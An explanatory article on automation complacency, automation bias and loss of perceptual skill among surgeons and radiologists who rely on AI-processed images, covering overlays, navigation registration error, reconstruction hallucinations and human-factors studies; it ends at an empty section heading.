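# Automation complacency and the loss of perceptual skill in surgery and other work that depends on AI-processed images

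## Seeing depth through a screen, and the terms used

Laparoscopic surgeons operate through small cuts in the abdomen while watching a monitor that shows the view from a camera inside the patient. Colonoscopists search the bowel for growths in much the same way, radiologists read scans, and some aircrew and machine operators steer equipment they see only on a display. All of them rely on a picture to judge what a thing is and where it is.

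Software now does part of that judging. Here, an aid means software that marks, labels, measures, enhances or rebuilds an image for the person doing the task. An overlay is the box, outline or coloured area that an aid draws on the live image. A common aid in colonoscopy is computer-aided detection (CADe), which marks suspected lesions on the live video. Other aids use a scan taken before the operation. They depend on registration, which means aligning that scan with the patient's current position so that a tracked instrument appears in the right place on the scan.

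People may stop checking such an aid once it has proved reliable, a habit called automation complacency. Separately, they may become worse at seeing for themselves, or never become good at it. Assessing either risk requires knowing how well people see through a screen without help.

### What a laparoscope does to depth

*Observation in Laparoscopic Surgery* (Breedveld, Stassen and colleagues, 2000) uses the theory of visual perception to describe how a person looking directly at a scene judges distance. Some cues are in the picture itself. A near object overlaps a far one (occlusion), and a fingertip meets its own shadow at the moment it touches a table. Shading, texture and relative size also indicate depth. The two eyes receive slightly different images because they are a few centimetres apart. This difference, called binocular disparity, shrinks with distance, and beyond about nine metres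 the two images are almost the same. When the head moves, near things shift across the view more than far things do, an effect called movement parallax. The effort of focusing the lenses and turning the eyes inward also gives some information about distance. In open surgery, surgeons can use touch as well.

A standard laparoscope weakens or removes most of these depth cues. Its light comes from a ring around the lens, so it travels along the line of sight and casts almost no visible shadows. It has one lens, so there is no binocular disparity. An assistant usually holds the camera, so the surgeon's head movements don't change the picture. The picture does shift when the assistant moves the camera, but the cut in the abdominal wall acts like a ball joint and leaves the laparoscope only four of its six degrees of freedom, so the assistant can't swing it round to view a structure from the side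 and still keep that structure in the centre of the picture. The surgeon's eyes focus on the monitor, whatever the distance between the camera and the liver.

The surgeon feels only what a long, thin instrument transmits. Hatzipanayioti, Bodenstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Binocular Depth Perception and Performance Gains in Laparoscopic Skill Acquisition*, add that the narrow field of view can make objects look closer than they are. The remaining depth cues are overlap, relative size, texture, some shading and a little motion, all of them degraded. Other conventional endoscopes also have a single lens and a light at the tip, but a colonoscopist has more trouble finding a flat growth than judging its distance.

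Breedveld and colleagues describe how trainee surgeons who can no longer watch an instrument meet its shadow learn to compensate by taking the first deformation of the tissue as the sign of contact. This works, but they recognize contact slightly late, because the instrument is already pressing on the tissue by then.

A display can also convey depth by showing each eye a slightly different image, as the console of the da Vinci surgical robot does, according to *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery*. The benefit is modest. *Comparison of 2D and 3D visualization in minimally invasive and robotic surgery* (Chatziisaak, Labgaa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of general surgery with 4,824 patients. Fifteen studies found significantly shorter operations with a 3D display. Only three of the 19 that reported blood loss found a significant reduction, and complications improved in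 isolated studies. 3D showed no notable advantage over ultra-high-definition flat screens. Stereo-blind surgeons cannot use the extra depth cue, and *Age is highly associated with stereo blindness among surgeons* (2016) puts their share among doctors in general surgery, gynaecology and urology at 9.7%.

*Cue combination for depth perception in macular degeneration* notes that vision researchers often regard disparity as the most reliable depth cue. Breedveld and colleagues suspected that shadows and movement parallax matter more to a laparoscopic surgeon, and the modest results with 3D displays are compatible with that. Those results also suggest that experienced surgeons get a good deal of depth information from the cues in a flat picture.

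An overlay does not restore the lost depth, because a drawing on a flat monitor has no depth cue of its own. *The Effect of Luminance on Depth Perception in Augmented Reality* addresses this problem in laparoscopic surgery. Unless the designer adds shading or some other cue, a surgeon can't tell from the drawing whether a vessel shown in colour over a liver lies just beneath the surface or three centimetres down.

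### Perception as a skill that also fails

Reading such pictures takes practice, as suturing does. A surgeon has to learn where the ureter (the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder) is likely to run, and look there before cutting. They also have to recognise it when fat or blood half covers it, and judge how far the instrument is from it. Hatzipanayioti and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 60 to 80 operations to become expert in laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer. Much of that learning is manual, but a good part is visual.

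Their own experiment gives slight evidence about the visual part. Twenty medical students looked at dot patterns that appeared for a tenth of a second and judged whether a central disk was nearer or farther than its surroundings, 450 times in all. They also had four sessions of laparoscopic training. Those whose depth judgements improved most over the trials tended to gain most in speed and efficiency with the instruments. The sample was small and the experiment manipulated neither skill, so the result could simply mean that some students learn demanding visual tasks faster than others.

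Trained perception still goes wrong, and the best-known evidence comes from gallbladder surgery. The gallbladder empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon must cut the cystic duct but not the common duct. Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, analysed 252 operations in which the surgeon had injured a main duct. They used operation notes, X-rays and 22 unedited videotapes, and traced 97% of the injuries primarily to misperception and 3% to faulty technique.

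In the most common pattern, 61% of cases, the surgeon cut completely through the common duct, mistaking it for the cystic duct. Tissue held the neck of the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the real cystic duct. Pulling on the gallbladder made the common duct appear to run straight into it. As the surgeon cleared away the surrounding tissue, the common duct began to move with the gallbladder, as a cystic duct does, so careful dissection reinforced the mistake.

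In 188 of the 252 cases (75%), the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised the other 64 injuries on the day, but only 15 of them early enough to limit the damage. In 60 of the operations, surgeons had routinely taken X-rays with dye in the ducts. The injury was visible in 43 of these images, and surgeons read nine of those correctly. Way and colleagues attribute the misreadings to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement one has already made.

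The 97% figure depends heavily on how Way and colleagues defined misperception. They counted an error as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut one duct after mistaking it for another, or injured an unseen duct while believing it was a safe distance away. They classed only clumsy dissection as an error of skill. Under these definitions, almost any cut through the wrong duct is a misperception, even if the surgeon should have exposed more of the anatomy first, which another reviewer might call poor judgement. The study also had no comparison group of surgeons who identified the ducts correctly despite the same deceptive anatomy, and fewer than one operation in ten was recorded on video. The finding that most of these surgeons did not know they had made a mistake is more reliable, because it is based on what they wrote before anyone had discovered the injury.

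Way and colleagues noted that this pattern was relatively uncommon in open surgery, and they suspected that the loss of touch contributed more to it than the loss of stereo vision. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reports that major bile duct injuries still occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of operations in recent large series. Cosma and colleagues still treat the 2003 analysis as the landmark, and they found no study in which AI had reduced the number of injuries.

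More recent evidence shows that surgeons can miss injuries that are visible on the screen. Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, showed 150 surgeons five short clips from real bowel operations, after warning them that some clips contained adverse events. Of the 75 who saw the plain video, 17 (22.7%) identified a ureter injury in one operation and 21 (28.0%) identified one in another. Only four and three of them, respectively, did so while the damage was happening. The surgeons who saw the same clips with the ureter coloured in by AI did better, at 40.0% and 50.7%, but about half or more still missed each injury. An injury to the pancreas was much easier to recognise, and 70.7% identified it unaided.

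Three injuries are too few to give a general miss rate. The reviewers also could not feel the tissue, had no memory of the preceding hour and could not rewind, but they were looking for problems and had no other task. A surgeon who is operating may also experience inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while attending to something else, which psychologists have tested with overlays on the screen. An aid therefore has to do better than an unaided surgeon, who may also miss things.

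### Complacency, bias and lost skill

People discussing these aids often run several different problems together. The table gives the sense in which each term appears from here on.

| Term | Meaning | With the aid gone |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Checking an automated aid less than its possible faults warrant, usually because it has been reliable | Should end |
| Automation bias | Giving an aid's output more weight than other available evidence justifies | Should end |
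| Omission error | Missing something because the aid did not flag it | Cannot occur |
| Commission error | Acting on an aid's wrong output | Cannot occur |
| Deskilling | Losing an ability one once had, through reduced practice | Persists |
| Upskilling inhibition (never-skilling) | Failing to acquire an ability because the aid did that part of the work during training | Persists |
| Mis-skilling | Learning a distorted version of a skill from an aid's errors | Persists |

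Suppose that software colours an artery red on a surgeon's monitor, and that the red has been in the right place for two hundred operations. The surgeon used to look for the pulse in the vessel and trace the vessel back to its origin before cutting near it, but has gradually stopped doing so. Then, halfway through an operation, the colour disappears. The surgeon became complacent when the checks lapsed, before the colour disappeared, and this would be true even if nothing had ever gone wrong.

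The red could also have drifted a centimetre to the left shortly before it disappeared. This would be a silent failure, a fault that leaves the display looking normal. If the surgeon saw something pulsing outside the coloured area but trusted the colour and cut there anyway, that trust would be automation bias and the cut would be a commission error. If the software left a side branch uncoloured and the surgeon cut it for that reason, that would be an omission error.

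Once the red overlay is gone and the surgeon knows it, the surgeon can no longer trust it too much and has to find the artery by eye. A surgeon who does this as well as before the overlay was introduced has lost no skill, even if they were complacent during the last two hundred operations. One who used to do it well and now struggles is deskilled. A younger colleague who always trained with the overlay and never learned to find the artery without it shows upskilling inhibition. Complacency and bias are ways of using an aid, so they should stop when the aid is removed, but a lack of skill remains and becomes apparent.

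The example is simpler than real surgery. If the colour vanishes and the surgeon does not notice, they may assume that an unmarked area has no artery and keep relying on the colour. When the colour is lost suddenly, the surgeon also has no mental map of where the artery runs, because the screen had been showing it until then. That alone may make the next few minutes go badly, so poor performance just after an aid fails is weak evidence of deskilling.

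Deskilling is also hard to notice in oneself, because a surgeon who keeps operating successfully with the overlay has little reason to wonder how the operation would go without it.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, treat deskilling in people who already have a skill and upskilling inhibition in trainees as related but distinct threats. Trainees normally learn by taking on harder cases under supervision, and they may make fewer real decisions if software keeps supplying the answer. Upskilling inhibition is also called *never-skilling*. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing that term alongside deskilling and mis-skilling, and notes that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career.

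Researchers have coined terms for skill loss faster than they have measured it. Natali and colleagues found 22 papers for their systematic review of AI and deskilling in medicine. Six were interview studies about what people believed or feared, and the other 16 were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Some writers argued that relying too much on AI erodes skill, while others argued that eroded skill makes people rely on AI. Both could be true, in which case each would reinforce the other. Natali and colleagues call the conclusive evidence limited, and they accept that AI can also build skill as a training tool.

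### What a study would have to compare

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to measure people working with the aid on, the same people working with it off, and comparable people who have never used it. Suppose that surgeons find the artery in 95 of 100 test clips with the overlay on, and in 80 with it off. The difference of 15 is what the overlay adds for them today, but it doesn't show whether they have lost any skill.

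Whether the users have lost skill depends on how well surgeons who never had the overlay do. If those surgeons also find the artery in 80 clips, the users have lost nothing. If they find it in 90, the users find it in ten fewer clips without help than they might have. That would point to deskilling among surgeons who were fully trained before the overlay arrived, and to upskilling inhibition among those who trained with it. Patients would still be better off with the overlay for as long as it worked, because surgeons using it find the artery in 95 clips.

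The usual measure in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. A Polish colonoscopy study compared doctors' unaided ADR before and after they began using AI. In a before-and-after comparison, each doctor serves as their own baseline, but anything else that changed over the same months, such as the mix of patients, can also affect the result. Adding a comparison group that never used AI guards against this, but hospitals that buy an aid early may differ from those that do not. Random assignment deals with both problems, if a hospital is willing to keep the aid from some of its staff for long enough.

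Before a test of unaided performance, participants should know that the aid is off and have a little time to get used to working without it. Otherwise a low score may reflect misplaced trust in the aid or brief disorientation, which a researcher could easily mistake for lost skill.

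## How the aids produce their pictures and how those pictures go wrong

Aids for image-based work differ mainly in where their information comes from. Some label live video, and navigation systems show a tracked instrument on an earlier scan. Reconstruction software makes the picture itself from measurements too few or too noisy to give a good picture directly. The source of the information largely determines which faults can occur and whether anyone looking at the screen could notice them.

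### Labels on live video

A segmentation network assigns each pixel of a video frame to a structure, such as an artery, or to the background. CADe in colonoscopy is usually coarser and draws a box. Both learn from frames on which people have marked the right answer.

*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation...* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the use of such a network during operations on the pituitary gland. The gland lies under the brain in a bony hollow called the sella. To remove a tumour, surgeons pass an endoscope through the nose and open the bone. The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run close by on either side.

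The team chose 2,157 frames from videos of 110 patients. Two neurosurgical residents outlined the sella, the carotids and other structures, and a senior surgeon spot-checked their work. The team trained the network on frames from 97 of the patients and tested it on the other 13. During surgery, a computer copies the endoscope's video, runs it through the network at 24 frames a second and shows the outlines on a second monitor 50 to 100 milliseconds later, leaving the main monitor unchanged. The surgeon turns the outlines on with a foot pedal, and a second pedal adds a confidence percentage.

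On the test patients, the network found 88.0% of the pixels that the residents had marked as sella (its recall), and 84.7% of the pixels it labelled as sella were correct (its precision). It did much worse on the carotid arteries, where it missed about six-sevenths of the marked pixels (recall 13.6%) and nearly half of the pixels it labelled as carotid were wrong (precision 54.3%). The team considered the sella result good enough to begin with and planned to improve the carotid labels during the trial.

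The study included eight patients. In two operations on the same day, the computer failed to start. In the first patient, the network labelled part of a carotid region as sella, so the outline of the area that is safe to open included an unsafe area. The team then added carotid outlines, but in the fourth patient these covered only the centre of the bulge that the artery makes in the bone. In the sixth, who had already had two such operations, the sella and carotid outlines were both only partly right. The surgical team criticised the accuracy at the carotids and complained that instruments entering the view hid or distorted the overlay. The carotid outline changed from frame to frame even after smoothing. By the eighth patient, the team judged it more accurate and steadier.

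The system harmed no patients, but the trial could hardly have shown whether relying on the outlines is dangerous, because one surgical team used them only briefly, to get their bearings before opening the bone and the membrane behind it. At that point the team also routinely uses navigation and a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow. The team had retrained the network on all 110 patients before using it, so the test figures describe an earlier version, and the evidence for the retrained version's accuracy in the operating room is observers' judgement.

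The confidence percentage can mislead too. The software averages the network's probabilities over the labelled region. Any stretch of artery that the network missed is outside that region and can't lower the average, so an outline around a small fragment of the carotid could have a high score. Khan and colleagues describe the percentage as the model's confidence in the outline shown and distinguish it from accuracy.

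Developers mostly judge these networks by scores such as overlap with a hand-drawn outline. *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?* (de Jong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with surgeons' ratings. The researchers showed 26 surgeons 12 short clips of robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus, each with and without an overlay. The clips contained 46 labelled structures, and the researchers prepared correct outlines for all 8,326 frames. Overlap and steadiness over time matched the surgeons' ratings best. The Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest error at an edge, matched them less consistently.

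In their written comments, the surgeons described errors that the scores largely did not reflect. Some labels spread across the planes where a surgeon would cut, and sometimes the networks briefly labelled the airway as a nerve or as the pericardium, the sac around the heart. A wrong label that lasts half a second affects only 2.5% of a 20-second clip, so it barely changes an average, but it could matter a good deal to a surgeon about to cut. Several surgeons also wanted labels for lymph nodes and for the small arteries that run from the aorta to the oesophagus. The networks had no category for either, so greater accuracy on their existing categories would not have added these labels.

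The eight novices in the group, who had taken part in ten or fewer such operations, gave higher ratings that followed the scores less closely. This suggests that the surgeons who could gain most from a label are also the least able to tell when it is wrong, though the sample is small and rating a clip is easier than operating.

To reduce flicker, de Jong and colleagues averaged each prediction with the nine before it, giving recent frames more weight. At 25 frames a second, this smoothing delays the overlay by about 0.12 seconds on average, so an outline on tissue moving at 20 millimetres a second would trail the tissue by roughly two millimetres. The surgeons disliked flicker, but smoothing it away also removes one of the few visible signs that a network's prediction is uncertain.

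### Navigation from an earlier scan

To register a CT or MRI scan to the patient, staff commonly stick small markers, or fiducials, to the skin before the scan. In the operating room, the surgeon touches each marker with a pointer tracked by a camera or a magnetic sensor. Software then finds the shift and rotation that bring the touched points closest to the same markers on the scan. It can apply them to any tracked instrument and draw its tip on the scan. Other systems use anatomical landmarks or the surface of the face instead.

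*Registration Metrics*, the notes for University College London's course MPHY0026, distinguishes three errors. Fiducial localisation error (FLE) is the error in the recorded position of each marker. Nobody knows it exactly, so engineers estimate it from repeated measurements. Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the distance left between matching markers after the software has aligned them. Surgeons need to know the target registration error (TRE), which is the distance between the true position of some other point, such as a tumour, and the position the system gives for it.

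The standard approximation comes from Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Predicting error in rigid-body, point-based registration*:

mean TRE² ≈ (mean FLE² / N) × (1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²))

Here N is the number of markers. The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 refer to the principal axes of the marker arrangement, three perpendicular lines through its centre. Each d is the distance from the target to one of those axes, and each f is the root-mean-square distance of the markers from the same axis. The means are averages over many registrations with the same layout.

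Suppose FLE is 2 mm and there are four markers with every f equal to 50 mm, as at the corners of a regular tetrahedron with 100 mm edges. At the centre of the markers every d is zero, so mean TRE² is 4/4 = 1 and the error is 1 mm. If every d is 100 mm, the target is about 122 mm from the centre and each d²/f² is 4. The bracket becomes 1 + 4 = 5, and the error is √5, or about 2.2 mm. The error grows because small errors of rotation move distant points further. One degree moves a point 100 mm from the axis by 1.7 mm.

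A system can't measure target registration error (TRE) during registration, because it has no independent record of where the target is. *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* notes that fiducial registration error (FRE) is the only indicator of accuracy available at that stage. Its expected size follows the formula mean FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × mean FLE², where N is the number of fiducials and FLE is the error in locating them. The formula doesn't include the distance to the target.

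| Markers | Target | Expected FRE | Expected TRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | At the markers' centre | 1.4 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 4 | Every d = 100 mm | 1.4 mm | 2.2 mm |
| 8, equally spread out | Every d = 100 mm | 1.7 mm | 1.6 mm |

With four markers, a surgeon would see an error of about 1.4 mm on the screen whether the target was near or far. Adding four more markers would increase the displayed error but make the instrument's position more accurate.

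The displayed error does not distinguish a good registration from a bad one with the same marker layout. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, showed that the fit of the markers in a given patient carries no information about the true accuracy in that patient, and he urged surgeons to stop using the fit to judge accuracy. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, had already shown that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that line up best, because the fit follows an outlying marker closely, along with any error the surgeon made in touching it. These results assume random, independent errors, so a very large displayed error can still expose a blunder, such as touching the markers in the wrong order.

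Real organs also bend. In *Toward augmented reality in laparoscopic liver surgery using electromagnetic tracking*, Olthof, Venix and colleagues (2026) glued a tracking sensor to the liver beside the tumour and registered the scan to landmarks inside and on the liver. Registration worked in 13 of 14 patients, with a mean TRE of 6.3 mm and a mean FRE of 8.1 mm. One patient had an FRE of 11.4 mm but a TRE of only 1.0 mm, while another had a lower FRE of 5.8 mm but a TRE of 8.2 mm. The correlation between the two errors, calculated from the paper's table of 13 patients, is about 0.35, and much of that comes from one patient in whom both were small. Thirteen patients are too few to confirm or contradict Fitzpatrick, but nobody could have picked out the accurate registrations from the FRE.

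Olthof and colleagues measured these errors at the start of the operation. Later, the surgeon had cut and moved so much of the liver that the researchers had no true position to measure against. They recommend the system for orientation, and they did not use it to guide the surgery.

Brain tissue also moves once the surgeon opens the skull and fluid drains. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* gives an average shift of 4.6 mm at the brain's surface, with a maximum of 24 mm, and an average of 5.1 mm at the deep edge of a tumour. In the worked example, a 5.1 mm shift would raise the error at the target from 2.2 mm to about 5.6 mm if the shift and the original error were in unrelated directions, or to 7.3 mm if they were in the same direction. The screen would still show an FRE of 1.4 mm, because the system calculated it before the brain moved.

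Other disturbances do not depend on soft tissue. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* lists surgical drapes, skin retractors and drilling among the things that make navigation less accurate during brain surgery. *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement* reports that small movements in the spine after registration have caused errors of more than 2 mm and 3 to 5 degrees. Errors of this size matter in the neck, where a surgeon may be aiming a screw into a bridge of bone 4 to 5.5 mm wide.

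Drawing the scan over the surgeon's view instead of on a separate monitor barely improves accuracy. *Accuracy of Video Optical See-Through Augmented Reality Surgical System (VOSTARS)* cites a meta-analysis of brain surgery in which the mean target registration error was 2.5 mm with augmented-reality navigation and 2.6 mm with conventional navigation. Both depend on the same registration step.

### Pictures that software completes

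Radiologists would like faster MRI scans and CT scans that use less radiation, but both collect less information, so many different images fit the measurements. Conventional methods tend to produce a noisy or streaky picture from such data. A neural network also makes the picture resemble the images it was trained on, so the picture looks clean, but any detail that the measurements don't determine comes from other people's anatomy.

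An AI-processed image can show structures that the patient does not have or omit ones that the patient does have. Researchers call both errors *hallucinations*. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from the researchers' work at the US Food and Drug Administration. They reduced the resolution of CT images by a factor of four and had a network restore it. In one restored image, a single loop of bowel had become two. In another, some fat had the density of air. Radiologists look for air in the wrong place because it can be a sign of serious trouble. Most scanner artefacts are recognisable as errors, but these looked like anatomy, and the researchers could confirm them only by comparing the restored images with the originals.

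Their detection method makes this comparison one small square at a time. It separates the coarse from the fine detail in both images and flags a square if the images stop agreeing at too coarse a level of detail. The network was trained on smooth-looking CT images. On more images of that type, the method flagged 451 of 12,032 squares (3.7%), and on sharper images of the same patient it flagged 787 (6.5%). A newer network scored better on the standard measures of image quality, but the method flagged slightly more of its squares, 502 and 901 respectively.

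They also tested a network trained on adult brain scans on MRI scans of children, using a third of the usual data. The method flagged 43 of 196 squares (21.9%) in the network's reconstruction, 60 in a conventional reconstruction from the same reduced data, and two in one from the full data. The network had therefore improved the picture, but by much less than its clean appearance suggested. The method misses some hallucinations and flags some squares that contain none. It also needs a full-quality image for comparison, which a developer testing a product can obtain but a radiologist reading an accelerated scan usually does not have.

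A clean picture can hide a loss of information even if the software has invented nothing. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases three times in one session, once at full dose, once at about 54% of it and once at about 36%. They reconstructed each scan both conventionally and with a commercial AI product, and two radiologists searched the images without knowing which method had produced them. AI reduced the measured noise by 40% on average. At the lowest dose, the AI images had less noise in the liver than the conventional images at full dose (8.8 against 11.2 units).

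Yet the radiologists found far fewer small lesions in the AI images. Of 233 lesions no larger than 10 mm, they found 79.4% in the conventional full-dose images, 54.9% in the medium-dose AI images and 45.1% in the low-dose ones. The extra scans came slightly later, when the liver had lost a little of its contrast dye, which may account for part of the drop. The software removed the graininess that would have warned a radiologist that the scan contained too little information, but it does not seem to have erased the lesions, since the radiologists did equally well with both kinds of image at any given dose.

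Real abnormalities can also be lost in MRI. Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, showed that current methods can fail to reconstruct small and rare abnormalities, and they developed a way to generate several images that all fit the same measurements. If an abnormality appears in only some of these images, the measurements alone are not enough to tell whether it is real. In nuclear medicine, where scans show tissue activity, *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* includes an example in which AI noise removal created false lesions.

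Developers rarely ask doctors to look for such errors. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviewed 263 studies and found that only 21.7% recorded any assessment by human readers. Of the 14 studies known to have accelerated the scan eightfold or more, nine recorded none. The reviewers extracted the data at screening level, so the true share of studies that used human readers may be somewhat higher.

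Software that estimates depth from a single endoscope also has to fill in what the camera did not record. A small object nearby and a large one farther away can produce the same image, so a network relies on patterns of size, shading and texture it has learned. *EndoMUST* (Shao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) identifies changing light and sparse texture as the main obstacles inside the body, and *Endoscopic Depth Estimation Based on Deep Learning* (2025) adds that networks often depend too heavily on the textures or organs in their training data.

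Toussaint, Colleoni and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Monocular Metric Depth for Endoscopic Images*, trained four networks further on 2,000 computer-generated scenes and tested them on five sets of unfamiliar real images. The best network overall was off by an average of 1.3 cm on instruments in three kidney operations, and 81% of its estimates were within 2 cm. On images of pig tissue with a different range of distances, its average error was 5.2 cm, and only 3% of its estimates were within 2 cm. *Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes* (2026) reports an error of about 4 mm, but on synthetic images. With errors of a centimetre or more, a surgeon can't use the depth map to judge whether a vessel lies just under the surface, and the errors aren't visible in the map's smooth colours.

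### What a user could notice

For the person at the screen, it matters less which technology has failed than what the failure looks like.

| Fault | What the screen shows | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible loss | No picture or overlay, or one that freezes or flickers | The screen itself |
| Silent displacement | A normal-looking outline or instrument tip in the wrong place | A check against a landmark close to the target |
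| Missed structure | Ordinary tissue with nothing marked, or a scan without the lesion | A search of one's own, or another kind of image |
| False label | A clear label on the wrong tissue, or a structure that does not exist | Knowledge of the anatomy, or another kind of image |

Failures are easiest to catch when the aid visibly stops working. When the computer would not start in the pituitary trial, everyone recognized the problem without delay. When a single outline disappears, the reason is harder to tell, because the network may have stopped detecting the artery or the artery may have left the view.

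A surgeon can test for displacement by touching a recognisable point with the tracked pointer and seeing where it appears on the scan. But the skull doesn't move when the brain sinks, so a perfect match on bone doesn't show whether a tumour several centimetres below has shifted. Olthof and colleagues instead tested the registration near the tumour by comparing their model with live ultrasound of the surrounding vessels.

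When the aid misses an artery or a growth, nothing on the screen alerts the user, so only a separate search for the structure can prevent an omission error. A false label is at least visible, so the user can question it. An experienced surgeon may see at once that the aid has labeled an airway as a nerve, but a trainee who is still learning to tell them apart may miss the mistake.

One advantage of overlays over reconstructed images is that the surgeon can turn the outlines off and look at the live video underneath. A radiologist who doubts a reconstructed scan has no untouched picture to go back to, and may have to ask for a conventional reconstruction or scan the patient again.

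## Why people check a reliable aid less and follow it when it is wrong

When an aid has been correct many times in a row, its users have little reason to suspect a fault. In the early 1990s, psychologists measured the effect of such a run using automation that did not process medical images.

### How a good record draws attention away

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between high and low every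 ten minutes.

When people had two other tasks to do, those whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse after about 20 minutes at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. People could evidently see the failures when they looked, but those whose routine had constant reliability seem to have looked less when they had other tasks.

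A malfunction in that simulation was easy to recognise once someone looked at the right part of the screen. A flat growth in the bowel or a faint cancer on a mammogram is hard to recognise even when looked at directly, so a doctor can check the image carefully and still miss what the aid missed. The experiment shows how checking lapses, but we can't infer from it how much harm a lapse does in image work.

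Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute results like these to how people direct their attention. People depend more readily on an aid that is reliable and consistent. When other work competes for their attention, they give less of it to the part of the job that seems safest to neglect. They look at the underlying information less often, or look at it without taking it in. This habit grows stronger while the aid is right, because nothing bad happens, and weakens after a failure with visible consequences.

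Parasuraman and Manzey's model also covers automation bias. A radiologist who accepts a wrong label may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and given it too little weight. They therefore treat complacency and bias as overlapping problems, with attention central to both. They report that both affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent bias.

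The claim about training is hard to test. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped, if at all.

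The habit of skipping checks can last because each skipped check saves a little effort and does no harm until the aid is wrong, which may not happen for months. Suppose a labelling aid is wrong once in 200 cases and a surgeon uses it 400 times a year, which gives two faults a year on average. If the faults occur at random, the chance of meeting none in 100 uses is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. A surgeon who stops checking in January will therefore probably reach April without meeting a fault. The chance of reaching July without one is 37%, and the chance of a whole year without one is 13%.

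The surgeon may not find out when the aid is wrong. If a colonoscopist overlooks a growth that the software also missed, nobody in the room knows, and the patient may have no symptoms for years. Checking is the main way to learn how often an aid fails, so people who stop checking overestimate how reliable it is. Even someone who checks carefully learns slowly, because an aid that was wrong once in 67 cases, three times as often as in the example, would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no errors in 200 uses.

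### When checking less is sensible

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so the best strategy is to look most often at those that change most or matter most. Even a person who follows this strategy perfectly will miss some failures on the other displays. Moray and Inagaki argued that to show complacency, researchers must work out how often a person should have looked and show that the person looked less often.

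A simple inequality expresses the trade-off. A check is worth making if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the aid is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the harm avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of checking. With one fault in 200 cases and a check that catches 80% of faults, p × q is 0.004, so L has to be more than 250 times c. If the check takes 20 seconds, it is worthwhile when catching the fault is worth more than 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, of the surgeon's time. An outline drawn beside the carotid artery passes that test easily. A box around what may be a harmless fold of bowel might not, and a doctor who glances at the box and moves on may be using time well.

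To tell complacency from sensible sampling, researchers would have to record people's checks, through eye movements or requests for more information, as well as the failures they detect. They could then raise the fault rate or the stakes, tell the participants, and see whether they check more. People who are sampling sensibly should, but those who have lost the habit of checking may not. Measuring how the same people perform without the aid would also help, because sensible reliance should not make them perform worse over a realistic mix of cases.

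The 1993 experiment measured detection, so it cannot settle which account is right. Participants did well when they had nothing else to do, but both accounts predict that, because checking the routine then took no time from other tasks. Moray and Inagaki's account does not easily explain why Parasuraman and colleagues report the deficit for constant reliability in general. Some participants in the constant condition had a routine that was poor throughout, and a sensible sampler would have watched it closely. However, participants had at most two hours to learn how good the routine was.

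A 2007 synthesis by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon provides somewhat clearer evidence. They estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time before it helps, at least when people are busy. Some participants kept relying on less accurate aids and did worse than they would have alone. Relying on such an aid is hard to justify as a good use of attention, although people who don't know their own accuracy could easily do it.

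### Where doctors look when software marks the image

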